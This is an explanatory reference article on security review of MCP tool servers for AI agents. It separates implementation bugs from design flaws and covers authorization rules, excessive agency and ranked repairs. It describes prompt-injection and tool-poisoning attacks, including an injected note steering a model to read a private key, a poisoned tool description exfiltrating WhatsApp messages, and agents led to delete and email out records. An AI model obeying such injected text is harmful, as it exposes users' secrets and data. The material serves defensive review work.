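# Security review of AI agent tool servers: telling tools that should not exist from bugs in sound tools

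## What is a tool server, and what does its reviewer have to protect?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that carries out the actions the model chooses. The model produces only text, so it depends on other programs to read a file, query a database or send an email. A tool server is a program that offers an agent such functions, called tools. Its security reviewer works out what harm the tools could do and whether the organisation that wants to use them can accept that risk. A tool can be dangerous because of what its makers designed it to do, or because its code does more than they intended. A programmer can fix faulty code, but a tool that is dangerous by design may have to be removed, so the reviewer needs to know which kind of problem each finding is.

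Most tool servers now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Programmers build MCP software with libraries called software development kits, and the four main kits together get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the project's announcement of the current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

### One tool call, step by step

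Suppose that a user, Ana, keeps notes in a folder and connects her AI assistant to a small server with one tool. The example is invented, but the definition has the form that MCP requires:

```json
{
  "name": "read_note",
  "description": "Return the text of one note from the notes folder.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "filename": { "type": "string" }
    },
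    "required": ["filename"]
  }
}
```

Behind the definition sits the handler, the code that runs when a call arrives. In Python it could be this short:

```python
NOTES = Path("/home/ana/notes")

def read_note(filename):
    return (NOTES / filename).read_text()
```

A tool's name, description and schema (the formal statement of which arguments it takes) make up its contract, which states what the tool will and will not do. The model receives the contract but never the handler, and the protocol does not ensure that the handler matches the contract.

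A call then runs as follows.

1. The host, which is the application that runs the model, holds one client for each server, an arrangement that the Model Context Protocol (2026) architecture page sets out. The client sends a `tools/list` request and the server replies with its definitions.
2. The host puts the definitions into the model's context, the text that the model reads before it writes anything.
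3. Ana asks what she planned for Saturday. The model writes a structured call: the name `read_note`, with `saturday.txt` as the filename.
4. The host sends the call to the server as a `tools/call` request, perhaps after asking Ana to confirm.
5. The server runs the handler, which opens the file and returns its text.
6. The host adds that text to the model's context, and the model either answers Ana or writes another call.

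In step 3 the model only proposes a call, and application code performs it, according to a guide from AI Engineer. The guide also notes that MCP doesn't need a model, so an ordinary program can list a server's tools and call them. The confirmation in step 4 is a recommendation. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's chapter on the subject, says a human "should" always be able to deny a call, and in technical standards "should" allows exceptions, unlike "must".

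Steps 2 and 6 matter most for security because both add text that Ana did not write to the context the model uses to decide what to do next.

### Whose authority a call uses

A local server runs on the user's machine. The host starts it as a process and exchanges messages with it over stdio, the process's standard input and output. The server has the same privileges as the client that launched it, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* asks clients to warn users about this. Ana's notes server can therefore open her private keys and browser profile as well as her notes, unless it runs in a sandbox. If the server needs a password or key for another service, it reads it from its environment, the settings that the host passes to it at startup.

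A remote server runs on its operator's machines, and clients reach it over HTTP. The client sends an access token, a string that represents a permission someone has granted. If the server needs to call another service, such as a mail provider or a code host, it uses a separate credential for that service. This credential may carry access that the user has delegated, or it may be the operator's own key, which gives access to every customer's data.

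Either way, the handler acts with authority that the author of the argument may not have. The reviewer therefore has to protect much more than the server, including every file, account and network that those credentials give access to. The reviewer also has to protect the model's context, because anyone who can write to it can influence calls to the agent's other servers.

### The current rules on authorization

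MCP versions are named by date, and the current one is 2026-07-28. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) sets 30 March 2027 as the target for the next. The protocol launched without an authorization framework, and each revision since has added or tightened rules (Dhamsania, 2026, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*). A server from the first year may well rely on assumptions that the specification has since dropped.

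Authorization is still optional. For implementers who support it, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) gives different rules for HTTP and stdio servers. HTTP servers should follow a scheme based on OAuth 2.1, the draft successor to the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens. Stdio servers should not follow that scheme and should instead take credentials from the environment, as described above.

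Under the HTTP scheme an authorization server signs the user in, obtains consent and issues the token. The tool server only checks tokens. The Agentic AI Foundation puts the tool server's part as a question: "is this token valid here, and does policy allow this call". The main obligations are these:

- The client must name, when it requests a token, the server for which it wants one. It must send the token with every request.
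- The server must reject any token that the authorization server did not issue for it specifically.
- The server must not pass the client's token on to another service. For calls of its own it needs a separate token from that service's authorization server, as Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) spells out.
- Servers should state which scopes (named permissions, such as `files:read`) an operation needs, and clients should ask for no more than those.

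According to the official changelog, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July version adds new requirements for clients. They must check the identity of the authorization server that answered them whenever the answer includes it, and must not reuse credentials from one authorization server with another. The version also deprecates dynamic registration, which lets a client register itself with an authorization server that doesn't know it, in favour of metadata documents that the authorization server fetches from the client's web address.

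The same release also removed sessions from MCP, which matters for review even though it is not an authorization change. A server that must remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, now returns an identifier that the model must pass back as an ordinary argument. Under MCP guidance, a server with authenticated users should check on every call whether the caller may use that identifier. Without this check, a server would give one customer's basket to another who supplied the right identifier. Akamai, a security vendor, argued before the release that the new design removes some old risks, including session hijacking, but leaves developers to build the security boundaries.

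These rules cover which client may call a server and on whose behalf, but not whether the user wanted the call. If a stranger uses an email to persuade Ana's agent to call a tool, the call arrives with Ana's valid token and passes every check. The scheme also relies on a person to approve access in a browser. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists as future work a standard identity for agents that act while the user is absent.

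### What the protocol leaves to implementers

In the previous version of the specification, the Model Context Protocol (2025) maintainers wrote that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", referring to their own rules on consent and data protection. In *Compatibility at a Cost*, Yang, Bai and Lu (2026) tried to measure how much the standard leaves open. Of the 275 clauses they counted in the mid-2025 version, 59 (21.5%) were unconditional requirements, 78 were requirements that applied only in certain circumstances, and 138 were recommendations or options. Two revisions have appeared since, so the exact shares are out of date.

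The count is also a weaker measure of safety than it may seem. One optional clause has a server notify clients when its list of tools changes. Yang and colleagues found that the Python development kit did not send this notice, which let a server alter its descriptions silently. But a malicious server could withhold the notice whatever the kit did, so making the clause compulsory would help only against careless servers.

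The specification requires servers to validate all inputs and control access, but leaves each developer to decide how. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) reports that many implementations omit authentication entirely, and that those with authentication often cannot distinguish permission to read from permission to delete. It also found that logging was missing or minimal in many implementations. The guidance dates from May 2026, and some of its remarks on sessions no longer apply, but the July revision of the specification left authorization optional.

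### How an attacker reaches a tool

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that gets the model to follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a language model receives its user's request, the tool descriptions and the contents of a fetched web page all as text, and cannot reliably separate the instructions it should follow from the text it should only read. Suppose a colleague's shared note appears in Ana's folder and contains an instruction for any assistant that reads it to open `../.ssh/id_rsa` next. If the model complies, it writes a second, well-formed call to `read_note`. The `..` in the path leads out of the notes folder, and the handler above returns Ana's private key.

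In tool poisoning, the attacker places text in a tool's description or other metadata, so it enters the model's context as soon as the host lists the tools. The NSA guidance describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to an agent that already had a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious tool's description induced the client to hand over the user's WhatsApp messages. The server showed a harmless description at installation and switched to the hostile one after its second use. According to the NSA, the attack required only that the agent was connected to both servers and that the model followed the description. Even a careful reviewer who examined only the WhatsApp server would have had no reason to expect the attack.

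Norm Hardy described the confused deputy in 1988 with the case of a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. A user who had no right to access those records named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler was the deputy because it held authority for one purpose and used it on a filename that someone else had supplied. Ana's handler does the same when it uses Ana's rights to open a path that an attacker chose.

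MCP has its own version, which concerns consent. A proxy server that connects many clients to an outside service may use a single fixed identity with that service. Once Ana has approved the proxy, the service's authorization server leaves a cookie in her browser. An attacker then registers a new client with the proxy and sends Ana a link. When she clicks it, the authorization server recognises the cookie and skips the consent screen. The proxy then sends an authorization code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges the code for access as Ana. MCP therefore requires such a proxy to obtain the user's consent separately for each dynamically registered client.

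Least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires, limits the damage from all of these. If the operating system lets the notes server read only the notes folder, the request for the private key fails even though the handler never checks the path. The NSA gives the GitHub server as a counter-example. Users grant it blanket access, so its tools can read and write across public and private code repositories, and a compromised tool could copy private material into a public one. Least privilege can't stop an injected instruction from triggering a request for a note, though, because Ana's server needs access to the notes to do its job.

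### The reviewer's working assumption

A reviewer should assume that any argument the schema allows may come from an attacker. The model composes arguments after reading outside text, and researchers have got a model to repeat a tool call that an attacker wrote. The user may not be asked to confirm such a call. An attacker may also be able to call a remote server directly, without the model. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* says that an MCP server "accepts requests from any client that can send them" and that a server may hide a tool from some users without preventing them from calling it. Arguments sent directly will reach the handler even if the schema forbids them, unless the server checks them itself.

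A server like Ana's is safer than this suggests if only she can reach it and she wrote every note herself. But that safety depends on the setting, and it disappears once she connects a mail server to the same assistant. A reviewer who relies on the setting should record it as a condition of use.

### Who reviews, and what they can see

Four kinds of reviewer look at tool servers, and they differ in what they have in front of them.

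| Reviewer | Source code | Running server | Knowledge of the deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server's developer | Yes | Yes | Little: customers choose the data and the other tools |
| The organisation adopting it | If the code is public or the vendor shares it | Yes | Full, at least in principle |
| A registry or app directory | If its rules require submission | If it asks for access | Little |
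| An outside researcher | If the code is public | With an account or a copy, and permission to test | Usually none |

All four can normally read the descriptions, and some listings provide nothing else. A description gives a basis for judging a tool's contract. One of the specification's examples is a tool, `execute_sql`, that takes any database query as its argument, and anyone can see how much that permits without reading the handler. The description of `read_note`, however, wrongly suggests that the tool is safe.

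A running endpoint lets the reviewer send hostile arguments and watch the replies. A successful attack proves there is a flaw, but even a hundred failed attacks are weak evidence that the server is safe, and the replies may never reveal side effects behind the server. Source code is the best evidence of what a handler does with arguments nobody thought to try. For a remote server, however, the reviewer has to trust the operator that the server runs the published code and will still be running it next month.

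The adopting organisation is the only reviewer likely to know which data, credentials and other servers the tool will run alongside. The NSA advises adopters with a code audit process to apply that process's strictest profile to MCP servers, and to prefer a local instance for handling private data. It also advises them to scan their networks for servers that staff have set up without approval, which no reviewer will have seen.

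## How can a reviewer tell a tool that should not exist from a bug in a sound tool?

Ana's notes server returned her private key because its handler opened a path outside the notes folder, which the tool's description does not cover. A few lines of code would fix that bug. If the description had offered to read any file on her computer, the tool would have been working as described when it leaked the key, and there would have been no bug to fix. Security engineers have distinguished these two kinds of problem for decades, but they have never fully agreed on what to call them or how to separate them.

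### Where the distinction comes from

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for systems that protect data. Besides least privilege, they include complete mediation, meaning the system checks every access to every object, and fail-safe defaults, meaning it refuses access unless someone has granted it. Designers mostly settle these matters before anyone writes code, so a programmer can follow a specification exactly and still produce a system that violates the principles.

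In *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (1994), Landwehr, Bull and colleagues traced 50 documented security problems to the stage of development that produced them. If the source code clearly did what the specification asked, they assigned the problem to the specification. If the problem showed in the code and they could not confirm that it matched the specification, they assigned it to the code. They warned that some of these assignments were difficult.

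Gary McGraw, a software security consultant, introduced the present vocabulary of bugs and flaws after a workshop he chaired in 2003. Peterson (2006) quotes his definitions in *Bugs and flaws*, a thread on the Secure Coding mailing list. A bug is an "implementation-level software problem", by which McGraw meant a fairly simple error that is easy to find and fix. A flaw is a "design-level or architectural software defect". In a magazine column the next month, McGraw (2006) counted the misuse of "features" among flaws. This fits tool servers well because an attacker there often uses a feature exactly as its maker built it.

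The IEEE Computer Society's Center for Secure Design adopted the same terms when it brought together 13 specialists, including McGraw and Landwehr. In the group's report, *Avoiding the Top 10 Software Security Design Flaws*, Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues (2014) explain that a flaw may appear in code but results from a mistake or oversight in the design. They argue that the industry has concentrated on bugs and neglected design.

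The claim that 50% of defects are design flaws is best read as an experienced practitioner's estimate. The report itself gives no figure. The press release for its launch, IEEE Computer Society's *IEEE Center for Secure Design* (2014), quotes the number from McGraw, who had already used it in his 2006 definitions. His company, Cigital (2012), also put it on a slide. *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms*, a classification of coding errors, uses the other 50% to argue for attention to code. None of these passages presents a count of defects, and in the press release McGraw welcomes the Center as a chance "to gather real data". Landwehr and colleagues did count defects, and traced 22 of their 50 cases to requirements, specification or design and 15 to source code, but the cases were not a random sample.

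There also seems to be no count of flaws and bugs for tool servers. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 24 MCP vulnerabilities among 119 public records, most of them command injection, path traversal or remote code execution. Those categories do not separate flaws from bugs. If a tool offers one fixed command, an attacker who gets it to run another has found a bug, but a tool that offers a shell is working as designed when it runs arbitrary commands.

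### The deciding question

For each harmful effect, the reviewer can ask whether the harm would remain if the code followed the tool's whole contract, including its description, exactly. If the harm would disappear, it comes from an implementation bug, but if it would remain, the tool has a design flaw, because even a bug-free handler would let the agent do something the organisation does not want.

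Sets make the question more exact and help when one tool has both faults. The notation is original to this reference. An effect is one specific thing that a call can cause, such as returning the contents of a particular file.

- **P** is the set of effects that the deployment policy allows.
- **C** is the set of effects that the contract allows.
- **I** is the set of effects that the code allows under any schema-valid argument, running with the credentials it actually has.

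An effect in I but not in C shows a bug, while an effect in C but not in P shows a design flaw. The harm the deployment faces is the set of effects in I but not in P.

If I lies inside C, and C lies inside P, the tool can do nothing that the policy forbids. Patching the handler can bring I inside C, but it does not change C, so any forbidden effect that the contract allows can survive the patch.

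Comparing the sets also reveals two situations that are easy to miss. In the first, a tool is described as able to read any file, but its handler happens to refuse hidden ones, so attacks on secrets in those files will fail for now. The design is still flawed, and a maintainer who "corrects" the handler to match the description will expose those secrets. In the second, the code does something undocumented that the policy permits, such as keeping a copy of every query. This bug is harmless in this deployment but could be serious for an organisation that forbids storing queries.

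A developer can normally compare I with C. Only the adopting organisation is likely to know P, so it may be the only reviewer that can establish a design flaw. When estimating I, a reviewer should also check that the server enforces its schema. If it does not, I must include the effects of any possible argument, including those the schema forbids.

### A workspace with two secrets in it

Suppose a tool called `read_file` has the description "Read a file within the workspace." The workspace is a folder of 40 files. One holds the password to a production database and another a key for deploying software. The organisation's policy lets the agent read only the other 38 files. The account that runs the server can read 9,000 files on the machine, including these 40, and the handler opens whatever path it receives.

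An injected instruction gets the model to request `../../etc/passwd`, a system file that lists user accounts, and the handler returns it. The contract covers only the workspace, so this is a bug, and it exposes 8,960 files. A programmer repairs it by working out where the path really leads before opening it:

```python
WORKSPACE = Path("/srv/project").resolve()

def read_file(path):
    target = (WORKSPACE / path).resolve()
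    if not target.is_relative_to(WORKSPACE):
        raise ValueError("path is outside the workspace")
    return target.read_text()
```

The reviewer repeats the attack, and the server now refuses. The reviewer then requests `.env`, the file with the database password. Its path is inside the workspace, so the check accepts it and the handler returns the password. A stricter path check would not help, because the path is valid. The tool worked as described, but the policy forbids returning that password.

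| State of the tool | Readable files (I) | Bug: in I, not in C | Design flaw: in C, not in P | Harm: in I, not in P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As found | 9,000 | 8,960 | 2 | 8,962 |
| With the path check | 40 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| With the path check, and both secrets moved elsewhere | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The counts do not measure severity. The database password may be worth more to an attacker than the other 8,960 files together.

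Moving the secrets removes the flaw without changing the code or the description, but only until somebody saves another secret in the folder. The organisation could instead narrow the contract, for example to a list of named documents, and have the handler enforce the list. Or the system's owner could accept the risk and let the agent read the two secrets, which enlarges P to 40 files.

### Cases where the answer is unclear

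**The contract is vague or missing.** *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) reports that the metadata of MCP tools often specify only what a tool does. For example, the description "Read a file" leaves it unclear whether the tool is meant to read system files. A reviewer will call access to system files a bug if they read the description narrowly, and a design flaw if they read it broadly.

*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) tests tools' code against their descriptions and infers limits where the wording supports them. For example, it takes "path within the workspace" to imply that the tool must stay inside the workspace. Where the wording gives no such hint, a reviewer has good reason to record a design flaw, because the repair then begins with the contract. The maintainer writes down a limit and a programmer enforces it. If a programmer only patches the code, the limit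 exists only there, and a later maintainer may remove it as a mistake. Landwehr and colleagues instead assigned their unconfirmed cases to the code, but they were classifying past failures and did not have to choose a repair.

If a tool has no usable description, the reviewer has to reconstruct its contract from its name, its documentation or its maker's answers. The finding should state which of these the reviewer used, because a different source could lead to the opposite verdict.

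A tool's contract can also contradict itself. *From MCP Tool Call to Code Execution* (Olchikov, 2026), a security vendor's blog post, describes a training application with a tool called `process_numbers`. The tool's name and description suggest arithmetic on a list, but it accepts a JavaScript function as text and runs it, so a caller can execute any code on the server. Judged by the description, this is a bug. But if the schema asks for a function, it allows what the description seems to exclude. Olchikov recommends replacing the function with a choice from a fixed set of safe operations. This means redesigning the interface, so even a finding correctly called a bug may need more than a patch to the handler.

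**The operator has given a sound tool too powerful a credential.** OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, says excessive agency in AI systems comes from too much functionality, permission or autonomy. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives the example of an extension that is meant only to read data but connects to the database with an account that can also insert, update and delete it.

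If the handler sends only one fixed read query, the tool cannot delete anything, so it has neither a bug nor a design flaw. The credential is still a weakness, because an attacker who found a bug in the handler could use it to delete records. *Bug Framework (BF) Introduction* (Bojanova, 2019), a presentation from the US standards agency NIST, locates weaknesses in requirements, design, implementation or operation. This one belongs to operation, and the operator can repair it by issuing a read-only account, without changing the tool.

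The verdict changes if the handler depends on the credential to stay within the contract. For example, suppose a tool described as read-only forwards any SQL it receives. The database refuses a deletion under a read-only account but carries it out under a stronger one. With the stronger account, the deployed tool has a bug because it can do things its contract does not allow. The developer is at fault if the installation instructions never asked for a read-only account; otherwise, the operator is. Either way, replacing the credential is probably the quickest fix.

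**The same tool can be acceptable in one deployment and unacceptable in another.** Landwehr and colleagues asked whether letting users install their own programs is a security flaw. They thought it was in an airline reservation system, but that forbidding it to the owner of a personal computer "would seem ridiculously restrictive". A tool that runs shell commands raises the same problem. In a disposable coding sandbox with no secrets and no network connection, the policy may allow anything the tool can do. The same tool would be indefensible in a customer-support agent that reads messages from strangers and has access to customer accounts.

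C and I can be identical in both deployments while P differs. A reviewer who reports a design flaw therefore has to name the deployment it applies to. A public registry can warn that a tool runs arbitrary commands, but whether that is acceptable depends on where each user deploys it.

A tool can also acquire a design flaw when its deployment changes. McGraw (2006), in *Bugs and flaws*, gives the example of a programming interface with no access control, which its designers may never have meant to expose but which became exposed over time. Similarly, a colleague might put a server written for one person's machine on the company network. Its code still matches its description, but strangers can now call it, which is a design flaw in the new deployment.

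### What each label leads to

A bug calls for a patch and a retest, which a programmer can usually handle alone. A design flaw calls for removing the tool, narrowing it, or asking the system's owner to decide whether the organisation will accept the risk. *Insecure Design*, a text from OWASP's 2021 list of web application risks, says that an insecure design "cannot be fixed by a perfect implementation" because nobody ever created the controls it needed. The category is still in the 2025 list, according to MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A06:2025*. Peterson similarly says that programmers can and should fix a bug locally, whereas the countermeasure to a flaw may belong at another level of the system.

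Adopters often cannot redesign a tool that someone else built. For external components in general, Arce and colleagues advise enabling only the functions the organisation intends to use. If the component still does not meet the organisation's security goals, they advise finding another, or documenting the accepted risk and informing the people it concerns.

Either kind of mislabelling causes problems. If the reviewer treats every problem in the workspace tool as a bug, the tool passes its retest with the database password still readable. If the reviewer treats the missing path check as a design flaw, the organisation may abandon a useful tool, or its owner may formally accept a risk that a programmer could have removed in an afternoon.

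Design flaws also become harder to remove as other software comes to depend on them. Landwehr and colleagues describe an early operating system that ran code from users' own memory with full system privileges. By the time people recognised this as a security flaw, removing it would have made the system incompatible with other software, so the flaw remained. An organisation that builds its agents' routines around one very broad tool could face the same problem, which is a reason to look for design flaws before deployment.

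Not all practitioners draw the line by the tool's contract. In *Bugs and flaws* (2006), Steven, a colleague of McGraw's, treated widespread problems as flaws and those with an obvious quick fix as bugs. When a problem was both, he advised applying the quick fix and then studying the design. He worried that a team that labels something a bug may repair one instance and miss the others. By the deciding question, 30 file tools that each lack a path check have 30 bugs, even if the omission is widespread. But his advice is still sound for such a server, since one shared check would be more reliable than 30 separate patches.

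### The case against a sharp line

Several participants in the 2006 thread rejected the distinction or doubted its value. Crispin Cowan held that "bug" and "flaw" are exact synonyms. Jeff Williams argued that a single problem can exist in the requirements, architecture, design and code at the same time. Crocker (2006), in *Bugs and flaws*, regarded coding errors as low-level design errors. Brian Chess said that under the best definition he had heard, a flaw is a successful implementation of what someone intended and a bug is unintentional. If that was the difference, he saw little use in it, because knowing the intent rarely tells you anything else dependable about a problem. McGraw disagreed with that definition, but he had already conceded that bugs and flaws are two ends of a "rather slippery range".

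A more general objection comes from *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* (Bishop and Bailey, 1996). The paper held that a taxonomy should give each item a unique place, and showed that earlier schemes could put one vulnerability into several categories, depending on the analyst's level of abstraction.

This criticism applies only partly to tool servers. Every tool gives the model a written contract, so reviewers have an agreed level at which to check the code and do not have to guess what the programmer intended. The criticism still applies wherever the contract is unclear, because the label then depends on what each reviewer thinks it promises.

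A maker can change a finding's label from bug to design flaw without touching the code. Suppose the maker of the unpatched workspace tool shortens its description to "Read a file", and the reviewer takes this to mean any file the server can open. C grows from 40 files to 9,000, and the bug becomes a design flaw covering 8,962 files, the same number the agent could wrongly read before. The harm is the part of I outside P, which does not depend on C. Reviewers should therefore judge a finding's severity from the code and the policy, and use the label only to choose the repair.

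No published study appears to have measured how often reviewers agree on whether a finding is a flaw or a bug, and the nearest measurements concern easier or different judgements. In *Python Import as an Execution Boundary* (2026), three reviewers sorted 385 problems by type and all chose the same type in 93.8% of cases. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.915, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But those types describe patterns in code, which reviewers can see without interpreting a contract or knowing a policy. For *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026), researchers labelled faults in 407 reports from MCP projects but could not calculate agreement because they had no predefined labels. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* found that evaluators agreed less with risk labels predicted from descriptions after examining the source code. This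 suggests reviewers with different access to a server will sometimes reach different verdicts.

A disagreement between two automated analysers illustrates how much the reading of a contract can matter. Ananto and colleagues compared ToFu with VIPER-MCP, which confirmed 11 exploits on the same set of servers. Four of the 11 were in tools whose purpose is to run code or commands that the caller supplies. For one of these, VIPER-MCP sent a script-running tool a command to print `/etc/passwd` and counted the result as an exploit. ToFu ran the same tool more than 2,000 times and raised no alert, because running scripts is the tool's documented purpose. By the deciding question, ToFu's result was correct because this is not a bug, but ToFu did not test whether the tool belongs in any particular deployment. When the researchers checked ToFu's 508 candidate bugs by hand, taking account of what each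 server was for, they rejected 103 as not vulnerable.

None of this shows how much human reviewers would agree if given the same code, contract and policy. An organisation can find out by having two people label the same findings separately and each write down what they thought the contract allowed.

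## Which kinds of tool are unsafe even when the code is correct?

A tool with a design flaw is unsafe even if its code is correct. Most such tools have what OWASP calls excessive agency, which is caused by too much functionality, permission or autonomy. The term covers damage that follows from a model's bad output, whatever the cause. An attacker may have injected instructions, or the model may have misread an ambiguous request or made something up.

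In August 2026 OWASP (2026) replaced its 2025 list of risks, and excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. The security firm Citadelo compared the two editions in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). It reports that the ranking now gives a quarter of its weight to 6,639 incidents from public vulnerability databases and the rest to a community vote. It also found that the three causes of excessive agency are the same and the recommended fixes have changed little, so the 2025 examples below still apply.

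### Five tools for a mail assistant

Suppose a company wants an assistant that summarises each employee's incoming mail and empties the spam folder on request. The assistant uses a server with five tools. Each tool's handler does exactly what its description says, but all five use one administrator account that can open every mailbox.

| Tool | Description | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| `read_message` | "Read a message from the given mailbox." | Excessive permissions |
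| `send_message` | "Send an email." | Excessive functionality |
| `search_trial` | "Search mail (trial version)." | Excessive functionality |
| `fetch_url` | "Fetch any web address." | Excessive functionality |
| `empty_spam` | "Permanently delete all messages in the spam folder." | Excessive autonomy |

**Functionality** is excessive when a tool can do things the job does not require. The reviewer can often find it by comparing the verbs in the tool list with those in the job description, and here the job does not include sending. OWASP describes almost the same case, in which a malicious email gets an assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. Third-party extensions often cause the problem because they bundle reading with changing and deleting. Another cause is an extension that developers tried and replaced but never disconnected. In both cases,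 the fix is to disable the tool at the server, since hiding it from the model is not enough.

**Permissions** are excessive when the tool's credential allows more than the job requires. A tool list does not show credentials, but an argument that names a person, a customer or an account hints at excessive permissions. Here the tool takes a `mailbox` argument and uses an administrator account, so an instruction hidden in one employee's mail could make the assistant read the finance director's messages. This is a design flaw because the tool is described as giving access to any mailbox. If the description had limited it to the current user's mailbox, the same behaviour would be a bug.

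The fix is to remove the argument and have each employee authorise the server to read their own mail. The mail service then rejects requests for anyone else's mail, even if the handler has a bug, and access doesn't depend on the model to determine who may read what. Only `empty_spam` needs permission to delete mail.

**Autonomy** is excessive when a tool takes a high-impact action without independent approval. The job requires `empty_spam`, but a model that misunderstands a request could use it to permanently delete a customer's order that the spam filter had caught by mistake. For actions such as deleting, paying and publishing, the reviewer should check what happens between the call and the effect. OWASP recommends requiring a person's approval, either in the tool or in the system it controls. Making the effect reversible, where possible, may work better. If the tool moved spam to a bin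 for 30 days, the order could be recovered even if nobody spotted the mistake beforehand.

OWASP's categories include some bugs as well as design flaws. For example, its excessive functionality category includes an extension that is meant to run one shell command but fails to block others, which is a bug under the deciding question. A reviewer who copies OWASP's category into a finding still has to work out which kind of repair the tool needs.

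### How this relates to "tool misuse"

OWASP also has a separate list for agents, which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario introduced in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (December 2025). The list for language models treats the model as a component of an application, while the agentic list treats it as an actor (Invicti, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, 2026). The second entry on the agentic list is tool misuse and exploitation, in which an agent uses legitimate tools in harmful ways.

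Excessive agency is a property of the tools and credentials, so a reviewer can find it before anything goes wrong. Tool misuse occurs only when an agent acts. Removing excess tools and permissions leaves less to misuse, but an agent can still misuse a tool it needs.

The slide deck *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes an MCP tool that accepts plain-language commands such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker's text gets the agent to treat valid records as old, and the tool deletes them. The agent then uses a second tool to email the affected data out. The slides call the chain "in policy" because the agent had permission for every step, although no organisation would want the result. The deletion alone shows a design flaw, because the tool's contract never defines "old". A better tool would accept a number of days, refuse anything below a minimum set by the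 organisation, and archive the records instead of deleting them.

### Tools that accept a program or any target

An open-ended tool is an extreme case of excessive functionality. Its argument is a program or an unrestricted target, so nobody can list its effects and compare them with the job. Four kinds are common:

- A **shell tool** runs any command that the server's account may run, so it can read keys, install software and delete files.
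- A **code evaluation tool** can usually do the same through the programming language's own libraries.
- A **raw SQL tool** can read every table that the database account can read, and change or delete records if the account has write access. With a powerful enough account, some databases also let a query read files or start programs.
- A **tool that fetches any web address** sends requests from the server's position in the network, where it may reach internal pages that outsiders cannot. It can also leak data, because an attacker can have the model put a secret into the address itself.

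Reviewers can easily miss the last kind because "fetch" sounds like reading. Other open-ended tools have names that suggest ordinary business functions. One is `render`, which accepts a template and returns the finished text. Olchikov describes it alongside `process_numbers`, and both are in Bright Security's training application, Broken Crystals.

A template is text with gaps, such as `Dear {{ name }}`, that a program called a template engine fills in. Many engines also evaluate expressions in the gaps, and some expressions can call functions, so whoever writes the template may be able to run code on the server. Through `render`, an attacker can run operating system commands and read their output in the returned text.

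Olchikov advises that the server stop running callers' templates altogether, rather than try to filter out dangerous expressions. A filter would have to predict what every expression does, in a language that may offer many ways to write the same call, and it could become out of date whenever the template engine gained a function. A filter strict enough to be safe might allow only simple placeholders like `{{ name }}`, and callers would then have little need to write templates.

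Olchikov recommends that the tool accept the name of a template and a set of values. For a shop that sends two kinds of letter, the new schema might be:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "template": { "enum": ["order_confirmation", "delivery_delay"] },
    "customer_name": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 80 },
    "order_number": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{8}$" }
  },
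  "required": ["template", "customer_name", "order_number"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The developer now writes the templates, and the caller only chooses one. Inputs still need checks, but these are simple because the values are no longer code. The handler must insert each value as plain text. If it pasted the customer's name into the template before running the template, the old problem would return as a bug.

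### Replacing a shell tool with a file-writing tool

OWASP gives the example of an application that needs to write output to a file. A developer could let the model do this through a shell tool, but the model could then run any other command too. OWASP suggests giving it a tool that only writes files.

That is a large improvement, but a tool that writes any text to any path is still open-ended. Many systems run certain files automatically, for instance when a user opens a terminal or when a scheduled job is due. An attacker who can write to one of those files can run commands without a shell tool. The replacement therefore has to limit where it writes as well as what it does. If the application's job is to save text reports, this handler would be enough:

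```python
import re
from pathlib import Path

REPORTS = Path("/srv/reports")

def save_report(name, text):
    if not re.fullmatch(r"[a-z0-9-]{1,40}", name):
        raise ValueError("invalid report name")
    if len(text) > 20_000:
        raise ValueError("report is too long")
    with open(REPORTS / f"{name}.txt", "x") as file:
        file.write(text)
```

The name cannot contain a dot or a slash, so it cannot point outside the folder. The mode `"x"` creates a new file and fails if the name is already taken, so the agent cannot overwrite an earlier report. The description should state these limits.

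An attacker who controls the model can still save a false report, or thousands of them. A limit on the number of calls would reduce how many the attacker can save, but checking paths and lengths cannot detect a false report.

### The repairs, from strongest to weakest

The list below ranks the repairs by how much of the dangerous power each usually removes. A reviewer should start at the top and move down only when a repair would make the job impossible.

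| Repair | Example | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the tool | Switch off `send_message` | Everything the other tools can do |
| Split it | Replace a tool that manages documents with one that reads and one that deletes, and offer only the reader | The same power as before, if the agent gets both halves |
| Restrict its arguments to a fixed list | Let `fetch_url` open only three named pages | Harm through the listed items, such as hostile text on one of the pages |
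| Lower its credential | Give `read_message` read-only access to one user's mail | Everything that credential can still read |
| Require human approval | Ask the employee before `empty_spam` runs | Harmful calls that the person approves |
| Sandbox it | Run the server in a container with no access to the internal network | Everything inside the sandbox, and everything its connections reach |

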